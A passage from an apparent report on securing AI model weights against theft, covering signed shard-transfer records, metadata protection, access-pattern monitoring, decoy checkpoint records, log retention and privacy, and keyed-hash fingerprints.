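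| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model | Root hash, the source model's root hash, and precision |
| Pieces | Number of each shard, its hash and the share of the model it contains |
| Parties | Sending and receiving organisations, the responsible person at each, and the approver |
| Purpose | The approved task, the machines allowed to hold the weights, and a deletion date |
| Key | The key's identifier, but never the key |
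| Rules | Custody rules and whether the recipient may pass the weights on |
| History | Hash of the previous transfer's record, and the recipient's coverage after this transfer |
| Confirmation | Signatures from the sender and the recipient |

The recipient should check the shards before signing for them. If the developer sends an evaluator 40 shards and the evaluator confirms only 38, both sides know to look for the other two. When the evaluator later signs a deletion notice, it proves only that the evaluator promised to delete the shards, since a signature can't show that no copy remains.

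The history field lets the developer add up transfers across organisations, as long as cloud providers send their records back to the developer. If a cloud provider passes 100 shards to one evaluator and 100 to another, the two records refer to the same root, so the developer can see that a complete copy is now outside the provider.

A thief won't attach an accurate record, so moving weights without one should trigger an alarm. The approved storage systems can reject shards that arrive without a record, and the network filter can flag recognisable shards that leave without a matching one. Neither check works on an encrypted file that the filter can't recognise, so the developer still needs the read log.

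### Why metadata is hard to guard

Checkpoint metadata is small. If each entry in the shard list has a 32-byte hash and about 100 bytes for the shard's name and location, the list for 200 shards takes about 26 kilobytes. Size thresholds and egress limits are therefore as useless for protecting metadata as they are for protecting keys.

A thief who has the configuration does not need to infer the network's structure from the stolen weights. Knowing the shard locations lets an intruder spend less time searching, which gives defenders fewer chances to notice the intrusion. Training settings may be valuable without any weights, because a competitor can use them to skip some of the experiments the developer paid for.

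The metadata also has many legitimate readers. Every job that loads a model reads the configuration and shard list, and researchers open training settings to compare experiments. Requiring a second person's approval for each read would slow work down and would probably lead staff to copy settings into their own notes.

A developer can limit how many accounts can read the shard locations by storing them separately from the settings. Researchers usually need the settings but not the locations. Approved jobs can use meaningless shard names and get the locations from a lookup service when they start. If an account copies the shard list of a 200-shard checkpoint, it then gets 200 meaningless names, and each request for a location creates a log entry.

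### Access patterns and decoy records

For metadata, the number of different checkpoints someone looks up is more informative than the amount of data they read. A normal job reads one shard list and then loads the shards. An intruder exploring the system may open many lists without loading any shards. If a typical researcher opens the lists for three checkpoints a week, and one account opens 60 without running jobs that need them, the developer should ask why.

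Inventory software and search tools also open many lists, so the developer should give each tool its own account and compare its behaviour with its past behaviour. New employees and researchers writing a survey of past experiments will also cause some false alarms.

If someone uses 20 accounts to open three checkpoint records each, every account looks normal. Decoy records detect this better than per-account monitoring. The developer can add ten fake checkpoints to a catalogue of 500 real ones, each with a plausible name, configuration and location. Someone who opens 60 of the 510 records at random has about a 72% chance of opening at least one decoy, whether they use one account or 20.

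Opening a decoy record is weak evidence of theft, because an honest researcher may be curious about an unfamiliar name. Trying to reach the storage location listed in the record is much stronger evidence. The developer can put an empty, closely monitored server at that address and treat any attempt to read from it as a serious alarm. Decoy records also take up only a few kilobytes, so the developer doesn't need to store a fake 1,000 GB checkpoint.

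If each team's copy of the decoy record contains a different address, an attempt to use one also shows which team's copy leaked. But a thief who already knows which checkpoint to steal has no reason to open a decoy, and viewing the real configuration once can be part of their normal work. Neither method will catch that, so the developer should keep the most valuable training settings in a smaller store that fewer people can read.

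### Privacy, log volume and the central map

Comparing logs makes staff monitoring more invasive, because a manager could easily use the combined records to judge someone's productivity. The developer can replace names with codes and let software do the comparison. Two people, one of them outside the employee's management, should have to approve any request to link a code to a name.

A time limit on keeping records also protects privacy, but a short one would help thieves who work slowly. Google found Linwei Ding's earliest upload 19 months after he made it, and a one-year limit would have erased the record by then. For records about weights, two or three years seems reasonable. The developer can delete badge and location records much sooner and keep the coverage count, which doesn't need names.

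The logs take up relatively little storage, and the main burden is the staff time spent on mismatches. If each entry takes one kilobyte, 2,000 transfers a day in four logs produce about 3 GB a year. Reads are more frequent, but a million a day would add about 365 GB a year, less than half the size of the invented checkpoint. Full recordings of network traffic would be far larger, but the comparison needs only the time, machines and amount of data for each connection.

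The most serious objection to combining lineage, storage locations, access rights and keys in one system is that an intruder could use it to learn where every copy is and who can open it. Even the central inventory of production models that RAND recommends would reveal some of this. An intruder can already assemble much of this information from separate systems, but doing so takes time and creates log entries.

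The logs can still be compared without a readable map if each one replaces account, device and shard names with keyed hashes, which are fingerprints that nobody can compute without a secret key. The same shard gets the same fingerprint in every log, so software can match the entries without access to the shard's identity or location. Ordinary hashes wouldn't be enough, because an intruder could hash a list of likely names and look for matches.

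Investigators still need a table that matches fingerprints to checkpoint names. The developer can keep this table on a separate system, require two people to open it, and add decoy entries. These precautions slow investigations, perhaps by an hour, so the security team should be able to pause a transfer based on the fingerprint alone.
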